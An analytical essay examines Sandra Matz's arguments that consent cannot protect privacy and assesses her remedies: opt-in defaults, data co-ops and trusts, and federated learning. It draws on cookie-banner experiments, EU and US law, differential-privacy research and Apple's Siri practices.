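# Sandra Matz's proposals for data governance: data co-ops, federated learning and privacy by design

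## Why Matz thinks consent cannot protect privacy

Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist at Columbia Business School, studies how algorithms infer people's psychology from their data, and how companies and political campaigns can use those inferences to influence them. She took her doctorate at the University of Cambridge and joined Columbia in 2017, according to her staff profile, *Sandra Matz*. In her book *Mindmasters* (January 2025), and in essays and interviews between 2019 and 2026, she argues that asking each person for permission cannot protect privacy. She would rely instead on protective default settings, stronger rules, analysis that leaves data on people's own devices, and organisations whose members manage their data together.

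Digital footprints are the traces people leave when they use technology. In Columbia Magazine's *What Your Digital Footprint Says About You*, an interview about the book, Matz distinguishes the traces people leave on purpose, such as posts and playlists, from those they leave without thinking, such as card payments and phone location records. Psychological targeting means predicting people's psychological traits from these footprints and using the predictions to influence what they think, feel or do. In *The psychology of data*, an episode of the podcast Rotman Visiting Experts, Matz describes a campaign she ran with a beauty retailer. Extraverted women saw adverts about a big night out, introverted women saw adverts about time to themselves at home, and the matching raised both clicks and purchases. Matz objects to the terms on which companies get the data, not to the technique itself, which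 she has also used to help people on low incomes save money.

Those terms usually amount to notice and consent, in which a company tells people how it will use their data and treats their agreement, or their failure to object, as permission. That permission may mean little, because people may not realise what their data can reveal. Most people who tap "allow" on a map app understand that it needs their phone's location to plot a route. But the same location records show how often they leave home, and people with depression tend to move about less. Anyone who collects or buys the records might learn that the phone's owner is at risk of depression, as Matz (2026) points out in *Privacy isn't dead*.

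Her own research suggests that this inference is less reliable than the example implies. In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (2021), Müller, Chen and colleagues, including Matz, trained models to distinguish people with at least mild depressive symptoms from people with none, using only their movements. Given one person from each group, the best model correctly identified the one with symptoms 82% of the time among 57 students, but only 57% of the time among 5,262 people across the United States. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Training separate models for narrower groups, such as by age or ethnicity, did not help. On this evidence, a company that bought location data to find depressed people would mostly be guessing. The people in the data could still be harmed, since a lender might act on a wrong guess, and a company can combine location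 with many other records.

### The argument

Matz starts from the claim that people cannot foresee what others will infer from their data. In LSE Business Review's *Rethinking privacy in the age of psychological targeting* (2019), she, Ruth Appel and Michal Kosinski wrote that most people lack the knowledge to tell which records could expose something intimate. Even specialists can guess wrong. When Matz, a psychologist who works on these patterns, first heard that saying "I" and "me" a lot predicts a psychological trait, she assumed the trait was narcissism, but it was emotional distress. Someone skimming a consent form has little chance of guessing correctly. The information also does not have to come from the person concerned. Joël N. Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, notes that a map of social connections can expose relationships a person never made public.

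Consent also takes too much time. Reading every set of terms and managing every permission would be "a full-time job", Matz told Columbia Magazine. She admits that she just presses "accept all" when her baby is crying and she needs to look something up. Taken literally, "a full-time job" is a slight exaggeration. The law professor Daniel Solove, in *Murky Consent* (2024), cites a 2008 estimate that reading privacy notices would take a person about 201 hours a year, or five 40-hour weeks. By 2018 the notices of the twenty most-used apps were 58% longer, which at the same reading speed would bring the total to about eight weeks. Deciding whether to consent is harder than reading the notices. Solove writes that after more than 25 years of studying privacy, he still cannot say with confidence whether he should use a smart doorbell, because he would first need to see the company's contracts, security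 practices and algorithms.

The benefit and harm of sharing data are also hard to compare, because the benefit is immediate and concrete (the route appears on the map) while the harm is vague, uncertain and distant. Solove gives the example of an online store that offers a shopper 10% off in return for tracking her on its site. She knows what the discount is worth, but to work out the harm she would have to predict everything she might ever look at there and what an algorithm might infer from it after comparing her with all the other customers.

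Finally, data can outlast the governments and laws in place when it was collected. Matz writes that Germany was a democracy in 1933 but no longer one by 1934, and that census records of religious affiliation later played a major part in the persecution of the Holocaust. When the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022, ending a constitutional right to abortion after five decades, millions of women had reason to worry that prosecutors could use their search histories and location records against them. Control of a company can change too. On the Rotman Visiting Experts podcast, Matz described the "Evil Steve test", a thought experiment she credits to Apple, in which staff ask whether they would still be comfortable collecting the data if a chief executive who wanted to hurt users took over tomorrow.

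The census example supports the argument less well than the others. People generally answer a census because the state requires it, so the example does not show consent failing. It is better evidence for the broader claim that a store of personal data is dangerous under the wrong government, however the data was collected, which is a reason to hold less data regardless of what people have agreed to.

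Matz concludes that the burden of protecting privacy has to move from individuals to systems, meaning laws and technologies that make the safe choice the easy one. Better education would not be enough; she told Columbia Magazine that people need to understand data, but that she has become much less optimistic about how much that will help them.

### "It's worth it" and "I have nothing to hide"

In her 2026 essay, Matz suggests that many of the people who say they do not mind sharing their data have answered an easier question than the one she asked. When she asks whether they care about their privacy, they explain why sharing their data is worth it by listing what they get in return: navigation, film recommendations, a ride home.

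She thinks the swap misleads people in several ways. It sets a visible benefit against a hidden downside. It also draws attention to the few exchanges that benefit the user, when companies collect much of the data without giving people anything in return. And accepting even a good bargain does not show that someone is indifferent to privacy, because they might prefer to have both the service and privacy. This last point is the most useful, because if a company offers the two only as a bundle, people's acceptance is weak evidence of how they value each part.

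Other people answer that they have nothing to hide, which replaces the original question with "Am I worried about my data being out there?" Matz replies that privacy is about controlling one's information and has little to do with hiding wrongdoing. She adds that feeling safe today is a poor guide, because nobody can predict who will hold the data later or what the law will forbid by then.

Matz's evidence that people make these swaps is about a decade of conversations with students and lecture audiences. These conversations make the idea plausible, but they don't show how common the swaps are or whether people change their minds once someone points out the swap.

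### Privacy depends on context

In *Privacy in the Age of Psychological Targeting*, Matz, Appel and Kosinski (2020) proposed shifting the privacy debate from who collects which data to how they use it. A Facebook user may be happy for anyone to see which brands she likes but still regard her personality or her politics as private, even though an algorithm can predict both from those brands. So there is no fixed line between public and private data.

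They supported this with Pew Research Center surveys, which are now old and describe American opinion at the time. In 2018, 37% of social media users found it acceptable for platforms to use their data to target political messages, while 75% accepted the use of the same data to recommend events.

This argument draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. What a patient tells a doctor, for example, may properly go to a specialist but not to an employer. LSE Business Review defines a violation more loosely, as using data for a purpose other than the one the user originally consented to. But if consent protects users as little as Matz says, it cannot also be the standard that separates proper uses from improper ones. A company could meet that standard by listing every conceivable purpose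 in its terms. Nissenbaum's *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) offers contextual integrity as an alternative to notice and consent. Her version fits Matz's argument better because the norms of the setting still bind a company after the user has clicked "accept".

### Do people simply prefer the trade?

Solove reaches much the same conclusion about consent from a legal perspective. American privacy law relies mostly on a posted notice and a chance to opt out, and it treats silence as agreement, though silence is poor evidence of agreement. In a survey that scholars reported in 2002, only 0.5% of bank customers had used their right to opt out of data sharing. Perhaps the rest were content, or hardly any of them had seen the notice.

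The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a stricter standard. When a company relies on consent, one of six legal grounds for handling data, people must agree through a clear action. A pre-ticked box does not count, and each purpose needs separate consent. Solove considers this far superior to the American approach but still thinks it fails. Thousands of organisations handle each person's data, nobody can weigh that many requests, and people click on cookie banners to dismiss them. Simpler notices do not seem to help. Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested privacy notices of varying simplicity and found that the changes had essentially no effect on how well people understood them.

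Solove's argument strongly supports Matz's diagnosis but casts doubt on one of her remedies, opt-in defaults. He calls the push for more opt-in rules "doomed". He would keep consent but let it authorise much less. A company that had obtained it would still have to put people's interests before its own, respect their reasonable expectations and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk.

He keeps consent at all because some people want the discount or the free website and know roughly what they are giving up. This is the best reply to Matz, and it offers a reasonable explanation for why people leave the terms unread. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, whom Solove quotes, calls his own habit of not reading them "rational ignorance". For someone who values an hour at $20, spending 201 hours a year reading notices would cost about $4,000, so it makes sense only if it prevents more than that amount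 of harm. Most people probably doubt that reading the notices would prevent that much.

The reply also gives one way to interpret the privacy paradox, the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. In a 2015 Pew survey, 93% of Americans said it was important to control who can get information about them, yet only a small fraction ever read privacy policies. A defender of the present system would say that people show what they really want by clicking, and that survey answers take no effort to give. Solove thinks the paradox is a myth, because people often avoid thinking about things they care deeply about. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told Raconteur that people give in to convenience because they are busy and exhausted. Clicks alone cannot settle the question, because contented and exhausted users click the same button. It would be better to test this by offering people the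 same service with and without tracking, at the same price and with the same effort.

The reply most weakens Matz's premise that the benefits of sharing data are immediate and the harms distant. People often accept distant risks for present pleasures, and doing so is not always a mistake. Matz's own example is that she drinks five cups of coffee a day and enjoys it too much to stop. The premise is still true, but it no longer supports only her side, because it also explains why a sensible person would not bother to read privacy policies.

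Her claim about foresight holds up better. A person can only prefer a trade if she has some idea of what she is giving up, and here that depends on inferences nobody has described to her. People can knowingly accept an unknown risk, but someone who agrees to event recommendations has not agreed to political profiling. The 2018 figures suggest that many people would accept the recommendations and refuse the profiling.

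The reply barely addresses the premise that data outlasts governments and laws. Someone may sincerely want free maps in exchange for her location history, but she has not agreed to the uses a future government will find for it, and she could not have learned of them by reading the terms.

The problems with consent do not justify stopping people from sharing data when they want to. In their 2020 paper, Matz and colleagues pair protection with "disclosure by choice", meaning that people should remain free to give up some privacy for a better service.

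### How the remedies accumulated

Matz's list of remedies has grown over the years. In 2019, LSE Business Review published two. The first was direct regulation, such as a ban on psychological targeting in political campaigns. The second was privacy by design, which means building data protection into a technology and its default settings so that companies need people's active consent before using their personal data.

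Matz first proposed collective data management in 2023, in *How intrusive algorithms can become valuable allies*. She wrote that no one has the knowledge, time and energy to police their own data, so people should join small communities that do it for them. The law would require these communities, which she called data trusts or data co-ops, to act in their members' best interests.

The book added federated learning, a way of training a shared model on many people's devices without collecting their raw data. In *An Excerpt from Mindmasters*, taken from the chapter that introduces co-ops, Matz argues that co-ops would be natural early adopters of the technique because, unlike Facebook, they do not profit from seeing as much data as possible. She told Columbia Magazine that federated learning is a more interesting solution than changing the defaults, since it does not require anyone to trust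 that a company will still behave well tomorrow. Her May 2026 essay proposes much the same package of stricter defaults, federated learning and collective governance, but it gives data trusts as the example of collective governance and does not mention co-ops.

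## Opt-in defaults and the rules Matz wants

Since 2019 Matz has argued that services should protect people's privacy even if they take no action. She told Columbia Magazine that most services' terms let a company use people's data unless they opt out, and that some services require people to accept tracking or go without the service. Under an opt-in default, a company may not collect or use personal data until the person actively agrees. Matz treats opt-in defaults and federated learning as forms of privacy by design.

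### How the default is meant to work

Matz gives her fullest account of opt-in defaults in *The Case for Privacy by Design* (2025), an extract adapted from *Mindmasters*. Instagram promises that personal data lets it show people more relevant posts, but Matz cannot check this because she has no generic feed to compare with her own. Under an opt-in default she would start with the generic feed, and to get her data Instagram would have to show her that sharing it made the feed much better. If the personalised feed disappointed her, she could revoke access and return to the generic one, or move to a competitor.

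She sums up the rule as "no value, no data". The rule is about bargaining as much as privacy. A company that already has people's data has little reason to keep its promises, so making it ask for permission that they can later withdraw means it has to keep delivering value.

A side-by-side trial improves on a consent form because anyone can judge a feed by looking at it. But the trial only informs people about the benefit. After two weeks with a better feed, a user still doesn't know what Instagram has inferred about her mood, or who will hold those inferences in ten years. Matz herself complains that the benefit of sharing is vivid while the harm is vague, and the trial makes the benefit even more vivid.

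Revoking access also leaves a gap, because a company that stops collecting data may still hold what it has already collected and the conclusions it drew. Matz recalls that she could not ask the neighbours in her old village to forget what they knew about her. Revocation has the same limit unless it comes with a duty to delete.

Europeans can already make part of the comparison, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, including Instagram, to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. The personalised feed can remain the default, though, so the company does not have to persuade users to choose it.

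### Her proposals and the law in late 2026

Matz offers her regulatory ideas as possibilities, without the detail of a draft law. In 2019 she suggested banning psychological targeting in political campaigns and making opt-in the default. She and her co-authors wrote in LSE Business Review that the GDPR was unlikely to be enough, because most people agree to data use without much thought. In 2025 Matz added that governments could require companies with many users, or with sensitive data, to adopt technologies such as federated learning. She prefers such a requirement to changing the default, but does not say how many users or which data would count.

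Article 25 of the GDPR is the existing law closest to her default. It requires organisations to build data protection into their systems, taking into account the available technology, the cost and the risks to people. By default, organisations may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This resembles Matz's rule, but the company chooses the purpose. If the purpose is a personalised feed, the company can argue that it needs a person's viewing history. The GDPR also does not always require consent. A company can often rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, and people then have to object if they want it to stop. Article 25 does not name federated learning, so a mandate like the one Matz describes would be new.

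Europe has gone further on website tracking. In 2009 the EU revised its ePrivacy Directive so that users had to opt in to cookies instead of opting out, according to The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback*. This rule, which most people know through cookie banners, is probably the largest trial of an opt-in default so far.

In its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, the European Commission tried to reduce the number of banners. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, users could have made a one-click choice that lasted six months, or saved their preferences in a browser or operating system. Websites would have had to obey the browser's signal.

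The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected the browser signal in the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October 2026. Germany and France had opposed the Commission's plan, warning that it could hurt European business, as Tomas Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, sets out what the Council wants instead:

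- Consent would remain the general rule for cookies, with more exemptions, such as a site's own anonymous visitor counts.
- Refusing would take one click, and a site could not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months.
- The GDPR would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI with personal data, while people keep the right to object.

The second change would make it harder for companies to wear people down. The third goes against what Matz wants, because it would make opt-out the legal standard for AI training. None of this is law yet. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and then the institutions have to negotiate.

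The EU has come close to the ban Matz suggested for political campaigns. A regulation that took full effect in October 2025 allows online political advertisers to use personal data to target people only with their explicit consent, and bans profiling based on sensitive categories such as health, religion or political opinion. Personality is not one of those categories, so a campaign could still send different adverts to extraverts and introverts who had consented. The United States has no comparable federal law.

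Twenty-one American states let people opt out of the sale and sharing of their data, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, in its summary of *Good Luck Opting Out* (2026). Some browsers can opt out for them by sending each website a signal called Global Privacy Control. Twelve state laws require companies to respect the signal, as Farronato, Fradkin and Lin note in *Designing Consent* (2025). An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed because compliance was voluntary.

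But some of these laws, including Colorado's, generally do not allow a pre-installed browser to turn the signal on by default, because the signal is supposed to express the user's own choice. Matz wants protection for people who never make a choice, which these rules do not provide.

### What people do when companies ask

A right to opt out helps little if people cannot find the form. For the full EPIC study, Kraczon and Sherman (2026) listed manipulative design features identified in earlier research, state laws and federal enforcement cases, then reviewed the opt-out processes of 38 companies, including 15 data brokers, four social media companies and four dating apps.

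They found eight kinds of obstacle. Some companies offered no clear way to opt out of data sales, some required several separate forms, and some ticked boxes in advance. Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Meta Make it Hard for Users to Stop Data Sales* reports that about a dozen businesses, including Meta and Uber, made people log in or pay for a subscription before they could opt out. A checklist like this can show that the obstacles exist, but not how many people give up because of them.

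A field experiment by Farronato and colleagues measures that effect for cookie banners. They recruited 563 American adults, who installed a browser extension. When a participant first visited a site, the extension could show one of six randomly chosen cookie banners and, where possible, pass the participant's choice on to the site. Participants visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week.

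Participants usually accepted all cookies when a plain banner showed every option without manipulation. On the assigned sites, they accepted all cookies 65% of the time and rejected all 24% of the time. In their own browsing, the figures were 61% and 14%.

When participants had to open a settings menu to reject cookies, rejections on the assigned sites fell by 17.8 percentage points, or about three-quarters. Hiding the accept button cut acceptance on those sites by 46 points. Changing the order or colour of the buttons raised acceptance by at most 3.8 points.

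In their own browsing, participants closed 22% of the plain banners without picking an option. About 52% believed that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. Under a protective default, closing a banner would reject cookies, as these people already expect.

The experiment is only a partial test of Matz's proposal. Participants did not see a generic service beside a personalised one, so the acceptance rates do not show whether companies could pass her "no value, no data" test. They had also agreed to let researchers record their browsing, so they may be more relaxed about data than other people.

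Farronato and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate what different rules would be worth to users, counting both their preferences and their time. Someone who spends about seven seconds on each banner, visits 53 sites a week and values an hour at $36 loses roughly $4 worth of time a week. The model sorts users into three groups: 45% are "acceptors", 18% are "rejectors" who strongly dislike sharing, and 37% are "discerners" who vary their choices more. The table gives the estimated value in dollars per user per week, and only the differences between the figures are meaningful.

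| Rule | All users | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical US banner: reject button hidden, closing means accepting | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| EU-style banner: all options visible, closing means rejecting | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
| All options visible, closing means accepting | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
| No banners, every site rejects cookies | 4.98 | 4.76 | 5.03 | 5.24 |
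| No banners, every site accepts cookies | 5.81 | 6.94 | 0.37 | 7.01 |
| One choice in the browser for all sites | 6.63 | 6.94 | 5.03 | 7.01 |

With all options visible, the protective default is worth an average of seven cents a week less than the permissive one. That difference is too small to show which is better, especially since the paper's description of the model swaps the shares of people who thought closing a banner meant accepting and rejecting. If the model also uses the swapped shares, the order could change. The groups' interests also conflict, because the protective default is worth about a dollar a week more to rejectors and 26 to 35 cents less to everyone else.

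Removing the banners matters far more than choosing the right default for them. Even a blanket rejection of cookies, which suits only a minority, gives a better result than any banner in the table. The best result comes from letting people choose once in their browser. The Commission proposed something close to this, but the Council rejected it.

### An opt-in is still consent

These estimates assume that people's choices reveal what is good for them, which Matz disputes. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail when users do not fully understand the consequences. Over three-quarters of their participants named a drawback of sharing data, such as lost privacy or weaker security, and fewer than 4% were unsure what cookies do. But someone can know that a cookie tracks her without knowing that her browsing might reveal depression.

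Solove thinks a push for more opt-in rules is doomed because people cannot foresee what a company will infer, even when they opt in. Matz's best reply is that the default is meant for people who never decide. They don't have to read or predict anything, and their silence no longer counts as permission.

That reply covers people who close the banner but not those who click "accept", who may well be the majority. Their consent is as uninformed as before. To protect them, the law has to limit what companies may do even with consent, as a ban on psychological targeting in campaigns would. On Matz's premises, the ban is therefore a stronger proposal than the opt-in default. Kraczon and Sherman reach a similar conclusion about opt-out rights. Above all, they want states to pass strong data minimisation rules, which limit how much data companies may collect and use, instead of relying on notice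 and choice.

### Companies can undo a default

The law professor Lauren Willis doubts that people would keep a protective default. In *Why Not Privacy by Default?* (2014), she argues that companies have the motive and the means to persuade them to give it up. Companies design the screen, choose when to ask, and can make refusing tiresome. American banks did something similar after 2010, when they began to need a customer's agreement before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases. They persuaded many of the customers who overdrew most often to agree.

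This is a serious problem for the Instagram example. Matz expects a company to improve its service if it needs users' permission, but the company may find it cheaper to make the prompt more persuasive. Kraczon and Sherman cite an experiment in which even mild manipulation more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service, without the backlash that cruder tactics provoked. They also draw on Willis's later work to explain that enforcement is hard because a regulator may struggle to connect a misleading screen with a company's intent.

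Rules on design can address part of this. In the cookie experiment, hiding an option mattered much more than colour or order, and a regulator can check fairly easily whether refusing takes one click. But Farronato and colleagues did not test persuasive wording. It is harder to police, and companies would presumably use it more if they could no longer hide buttons.

Matz would do better to take control of the prompt away from the company that wants the data. Apple does something like this on iPhones. Apps must ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Apple words part of the request in a way that discourages sharing. Farronato and colleagues cite an industry report that put the consent rate at about 44% in 2024, well below the rate on their plain banners. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since people may regard phone data as more sensitive, but the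 direction of the difference is consistent with Willis's argument. A browser setting would shift control in the same way, provided the browser's maker does not profit from tracking.

### The cost of asking

Two Washington think tanks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and the American Action Forum, argue that the harms of opt-in mandates outweigh their privacy benefits. Their positions on this often align with industry's, but the argument deserves an answer. If most people keep the default, then under an opt-in rule even services they would happily share their data with won't get it. Those services may get worse, or lose the advertising income that keeps them free.

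The cookie experiment gives this some support, because most users are slightly worse off when closing a banner rejects cookies. Opt-in rules may also favour established companies. Participants were about 7 percentage points more likely to accept cookies on a site they normally visited than on one they had only heard of. A new competitor to Instagram would have to win people's trust before it could get the data it needs to improve, so the rule could protect Instagram from the rivals that Matz expects disappointed users to move to.

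The best reply to the cost objection is to compare opt-in with what Americans have now. Moving from the typical US banner to the EU-style one costs acceptors three cents a week and discerners 15 cents, while rejectors gain $3.54. These figures leave out companies' lost revenue, so they do not refute the think tanks' argument. They also leave out harms that users fail to anticipate, which would count in Matz's favour.

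Matz adds that companies would save money by holding less data, because a large store attracts thieves and is expensive to protect. She also told Columbia Magazine that constraints push companies to innovate in other ways. Both claims are plausible, but she doesn't estimate whether the savings would make up for the data companies would give up.

Much of the measured burden on users comes from being asked repeatedly, which a protective default does not require. Farronato and colleagues estimate that the time people spend on each banner would have to fall from seven seconds to 0.64 before choosing site by site was as good for them as choosing once in the browser.

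## Federated learning: analysing data without collecting it

Under an opt-in default, a company still holds the data of everyone who agrees. Federated learning is meant to improve the company's model without giving it the data. Matz uses the example of Netflix, which could send its recommendation model to a subscriber's phone or laptop instead of collecting her viewing history. The model would learn from her history on the device and recommend films. The device would then return an encrypted copy of the updated model, so that other subscribers benefit too.

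The example combines running a model on the device with training it there. A phone can run a model alone, but one person's data is rarely enough to train it well. Google's PAIR research team illustrates this with a new car-insurance scam. A spam filter that learned only from Alice's phone would let the scam messages through until she had marked several, even if Bob had already flagged the same ones. Federated learning lets Alice's filter learn from Bob's flags without uploading anyone's messages.

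Netflix is an awkward example, though, because it streams the films, so the company would know what each account watched no matter where the recommendation model ran. Federated learning suits data that a company has no other reason to receive, such as what people type on their phone's keyboard.

### How the training works

The Google researchers McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term and set out the procedure:

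1. A server picks a random sample of devices and sends them the current model.
2. Each device trains the model on its own data, typically while it is charging and on wi-fi.
3. Each device sends back a model update, which contains its changed parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine its output).
4. The server averages the updates into a new shared model and starts again with another sample.

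The average gives more weight to devices with more data. For a single parameter, the formula for federated averaging is:

w = Σ(n_k/n)·w_k

Here w_k is the parameter's value after training on phone k, n_k is the number of records on that phone, and n is the total number of records on all participating phones. The symbol Σ means adding up the results for every phone, and w is the new shared value.

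Suppose three phones hold 10, 30 and 60 records, and local training sets one parameter to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. Weighted by number of records, these values contribute 0.02, 0.12 and 0.30, so the new shared value is 0.44. A plain average would give 0.37, because the phone with 10 records would count as much as the phone with 60. The server repeats the weighted calculation for every parameter in the model, of which there may be hundreds of millions.

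Two models can solve the same problem with very different parameters, so it isn't obvious that averaging them should work. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of models to recognise handwritten digits, giving each model its own small set of images. The average was bad when the two models started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did much better on the full set of images than either model alone. In federated learning, every phone in a round starts from the same model.

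### What an update can reveal

An update contains no messages or viewing history, but it depends on them. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple language model with a separate parameter for each word. Training changes a parameter only if its word appears in the person's text, so the update reveals exactly which words she has typed. Updates to more complex models are harder to decode, but attacks are still possible. In *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2023), Pelikan, Azam and colleagues cite research in which updates to a speech model leaked information about the speaker. They add that audio can reveal a person's gender and health conditions, and Matz worries about unexpected inferences like these.

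The encryption in Matz's Netflix example does not solve this problem, because Netflix would hold the key. It only stops outsiders from reading an update on its way to Netflix. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes an Apple system with a similar weakness. Phones added some random noise to their updates and encrypted them, but Apple's server decrypted each update before averaging them.

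Secure aggregation also hides the individual updates from the server. Each pair of phones shares a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel out when the server adds the updates together.

| Phone | Weighted contribution | Mask | Value the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3.02 |
| Second | 0.12 | −1 + 3 = 2 | 2.12 |
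| Third | 0.30 | −2 − 3 = −5 | −4.70 |
| Total | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the right total without any phone's contribution being revealed. But the work required grows with the square of the number of devices, which, according to Paulik and colleagues, limited the technique to groups of a few hundred. Apple's system did not use it. A company could also cheat by running some of the phones itself. If it controlled the second and third phones, it could subtract 0.12 and 0.30 from the total and recover the first phone's 0.02.

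Even an honest total can expose someone, for example if only one person in the group has typed an unusual name. Differential privacy limits this risk with calibrated noise. The system first caps the size of each update, so that nobody can move the model very far, and then adds enough random noise to obscure any one person's contribution. Pelikan and colleagues give the standard definition:

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ

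M is the training process, D and D′ are two datasets that differ only by one person's data, and R is any set of possible results. The definition limits how much more likely a result can become because that person took part. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

The noise makes the model less accurate. In the 2025 version of their paper, Pelikan and colleagues, of Apple and Purdue University, measured this loss for a speech recognition model with about 250 million parameters. They simulated federated learning by treating each of nearly 35,000 speakers as a separate user. The error rate is the number of word corrections a transcript needs, as a percentage of the words spoken.

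| Training method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on collected data | 17.8% |
| Federated learning without noise | 19.1% |
| With noise, ε = 7.2 (about 70 million users) | 20.4% |
| With noise, ε = 4.5 (about 7 million users) | 23.7% |

The last two privacy levels are extrapolations. The same noise gave no meaningful protection with only 35,000 speakers, so the researchers calculated what it would guarantee among millions of users and assumed that the error rate would stay the same. Their calculation also requires about 200,000 phones in each round, whereas Paulik and colleagues reported that secure aggregation could handle only a few hundred.

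The guarantee allows a result to be up to about 1,340 times as likely with someone's data as without it when ε is 7.2, and up to 90 times as likely when ε is 4.5. Real leakage may be far lower than these worst cases, but the guarantee is much weaker than Matz's assurance that personal data never leaves its "safe harbor" might suggest.

### Does Siri work this way?

Matz's main real-world example is Siri, Apple's voice assistant. She told Rotman Visiting Experts that Apple trains Siri's speech recognition by sending the model to people's phones, so their voice data never has to leave the device.

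Apple has used federated learning for a narrower task in Siri. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2019 that it helped recognise who was saying "Hey Siri", so that one person would not wake every iPhone in the room. Paulik and colleagues list the wake phrase and the predictive keyboard among the technique's uses. They describe a different arrangement for recognising what people said to Siri, in which Apple combined a transcript from the phone with one from its servers and produced the final version on the servers. To check accuracy, Apple had people listen to the audio of several thousand anonymised requests.

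Pelikan and colleagues also call the combination of federated learning and differential privacy "largely unexplored" in speech recognition. Apple's system required both for federated training, so Apple probably did not train its main speech recognition model this way.

Apple's privacy documents also contradict Matz's account. In *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), Apple acknowledged that it sometimes trained Siri on audio recordings and that people had reviewed a sample of under 0.2% of requests. It apologised and stopped keeping recordings by default.

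Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, sets out the current default rules. Some devices process speech themselves, while others send the audio to Apple, which does not store it unless the person opts in. Apple does store transcripts by default, and may keep them for up to two years under a random identifier separate from the person's account and use them to fine-tune speech recognition. According to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, people who opt in to a further programme let Apple store their recordings and its employees listen to some of them.

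So Matz's account is more accurate for audio than for Siri as a whole. A transcript of someone asking for a reminder to take her antidepressants reveals about as much as the recording. Apple also treats using Siri as consent to these terms, which is the kind of permission Matz objects to.

Apple's earlier practices led to a class action, which the plaintiffs' law firm, Lowey, summarises in *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*. The plaintiffs alleged that Siri had recorded people who never said "Hey Siri", and that contractors listened to and transcribed the recordings to improve Apple's speech recognition. In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved a settlement covering accidental activations between September 2014 and the end of 2024.

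Apple said it settled to avoid more litigation, according to MacRumors' *Apple Highlights Privacy Commitment After Settling Siri Spying Lawsuit* (2025), and a settlement does not prove the allegations. But Apple also agreed to delete the individual Siri recordings it had collected before October 2019, according to ClassAction.org's *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*. Apple would not have had these recordings if Siri had worked as Matz describes.

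### Is stored data a liability?

Matz also makes a business case for federated learning, based on the cost of protecting a large store of data. On Rotman Visiting Experts, she argued that companies would be better off without the store if they could provide exactly the same service, and that they could advertise their privacy, as Apple does.

The Lopez case shows that stored recordings can cost a company money even if nobody steals them. But the cost was small for Apple. According to The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026), Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for the model behind its new Siri. The settlement covers ten years of accidental recordings and comes to about a tenth of one year's payment. Apple still keeps transcripts for up to two years, so it presumably thinks they are worth the risk.

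The data is worth more to a company that earns its money from advertising. A company that stores data can use it to answer questions nobody had thought of when collecting it. With federated learning, it has to decide in advance what the model should learn, and its engineers cannot look at the data when something goes wrong. Paulik and colleagues ran into this problem when they tuned speech recognition on people's phones. Without correct transcripts to compare the results with, they had to estimate the error rate from the software's confidence score for each word.

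The service may not be exactly the same either. In Pelikan and colleagues' experiment, the model trained by federated learning with the lower level of noise made 2.6 more errors per 100 words than the model trained in the ordinary way.

The business case for federated learning is therefore strongest for companies like Apple that earn most of their money from sources other than data. For other companies, a large part of the value of old data is the freedom to find new uses for it, which Matz wants to take away. They are unlikely to give up that freedom unless the law requires it.

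### Are phones powerful enough?

Matz calls phones "mini supercomputers" and notes that an iPhone has over 100,000 times the processing power of the Apollo 11 computer. That is plenty for suggesting words on a keyboard or detecting a wake phrase, but it is small compared with what the large language models now behind many services require.

Siri itself now depends on such models. Apple (2026) announced a version that runs partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers. The most powerful on-device model needs recent hardware, such as an iPhone 17 Pro or a newer Mac with at least 12 gigabytes of memory. The Next Web reports that the hardest requests go to Google's cloud and that the new Siri uses a custom Google model with about 1.2 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model of that size would take up 600 gigabytes, or 50 times the memory of a 12-gigabyte Mac, and training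 it would take more. The speech model in Pelikan and colleagues' experiment was almost 5,000 times smaller than the Google model.

A phone could train a small add-on to a large model, but it would still need to run the large model to do so. For now, Matz's premise holds for small and medium-sized models but not for the largest.

Federated learning would also solve only part of the privacy problem with these services. Companies can train language models largely on data they do not collect from their users. Apple trained its models on web pages, licensed collections and synthetic data, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). Users expose their own data mainly when they ask a question and the phone sends it to a server, and federated training does not change that.

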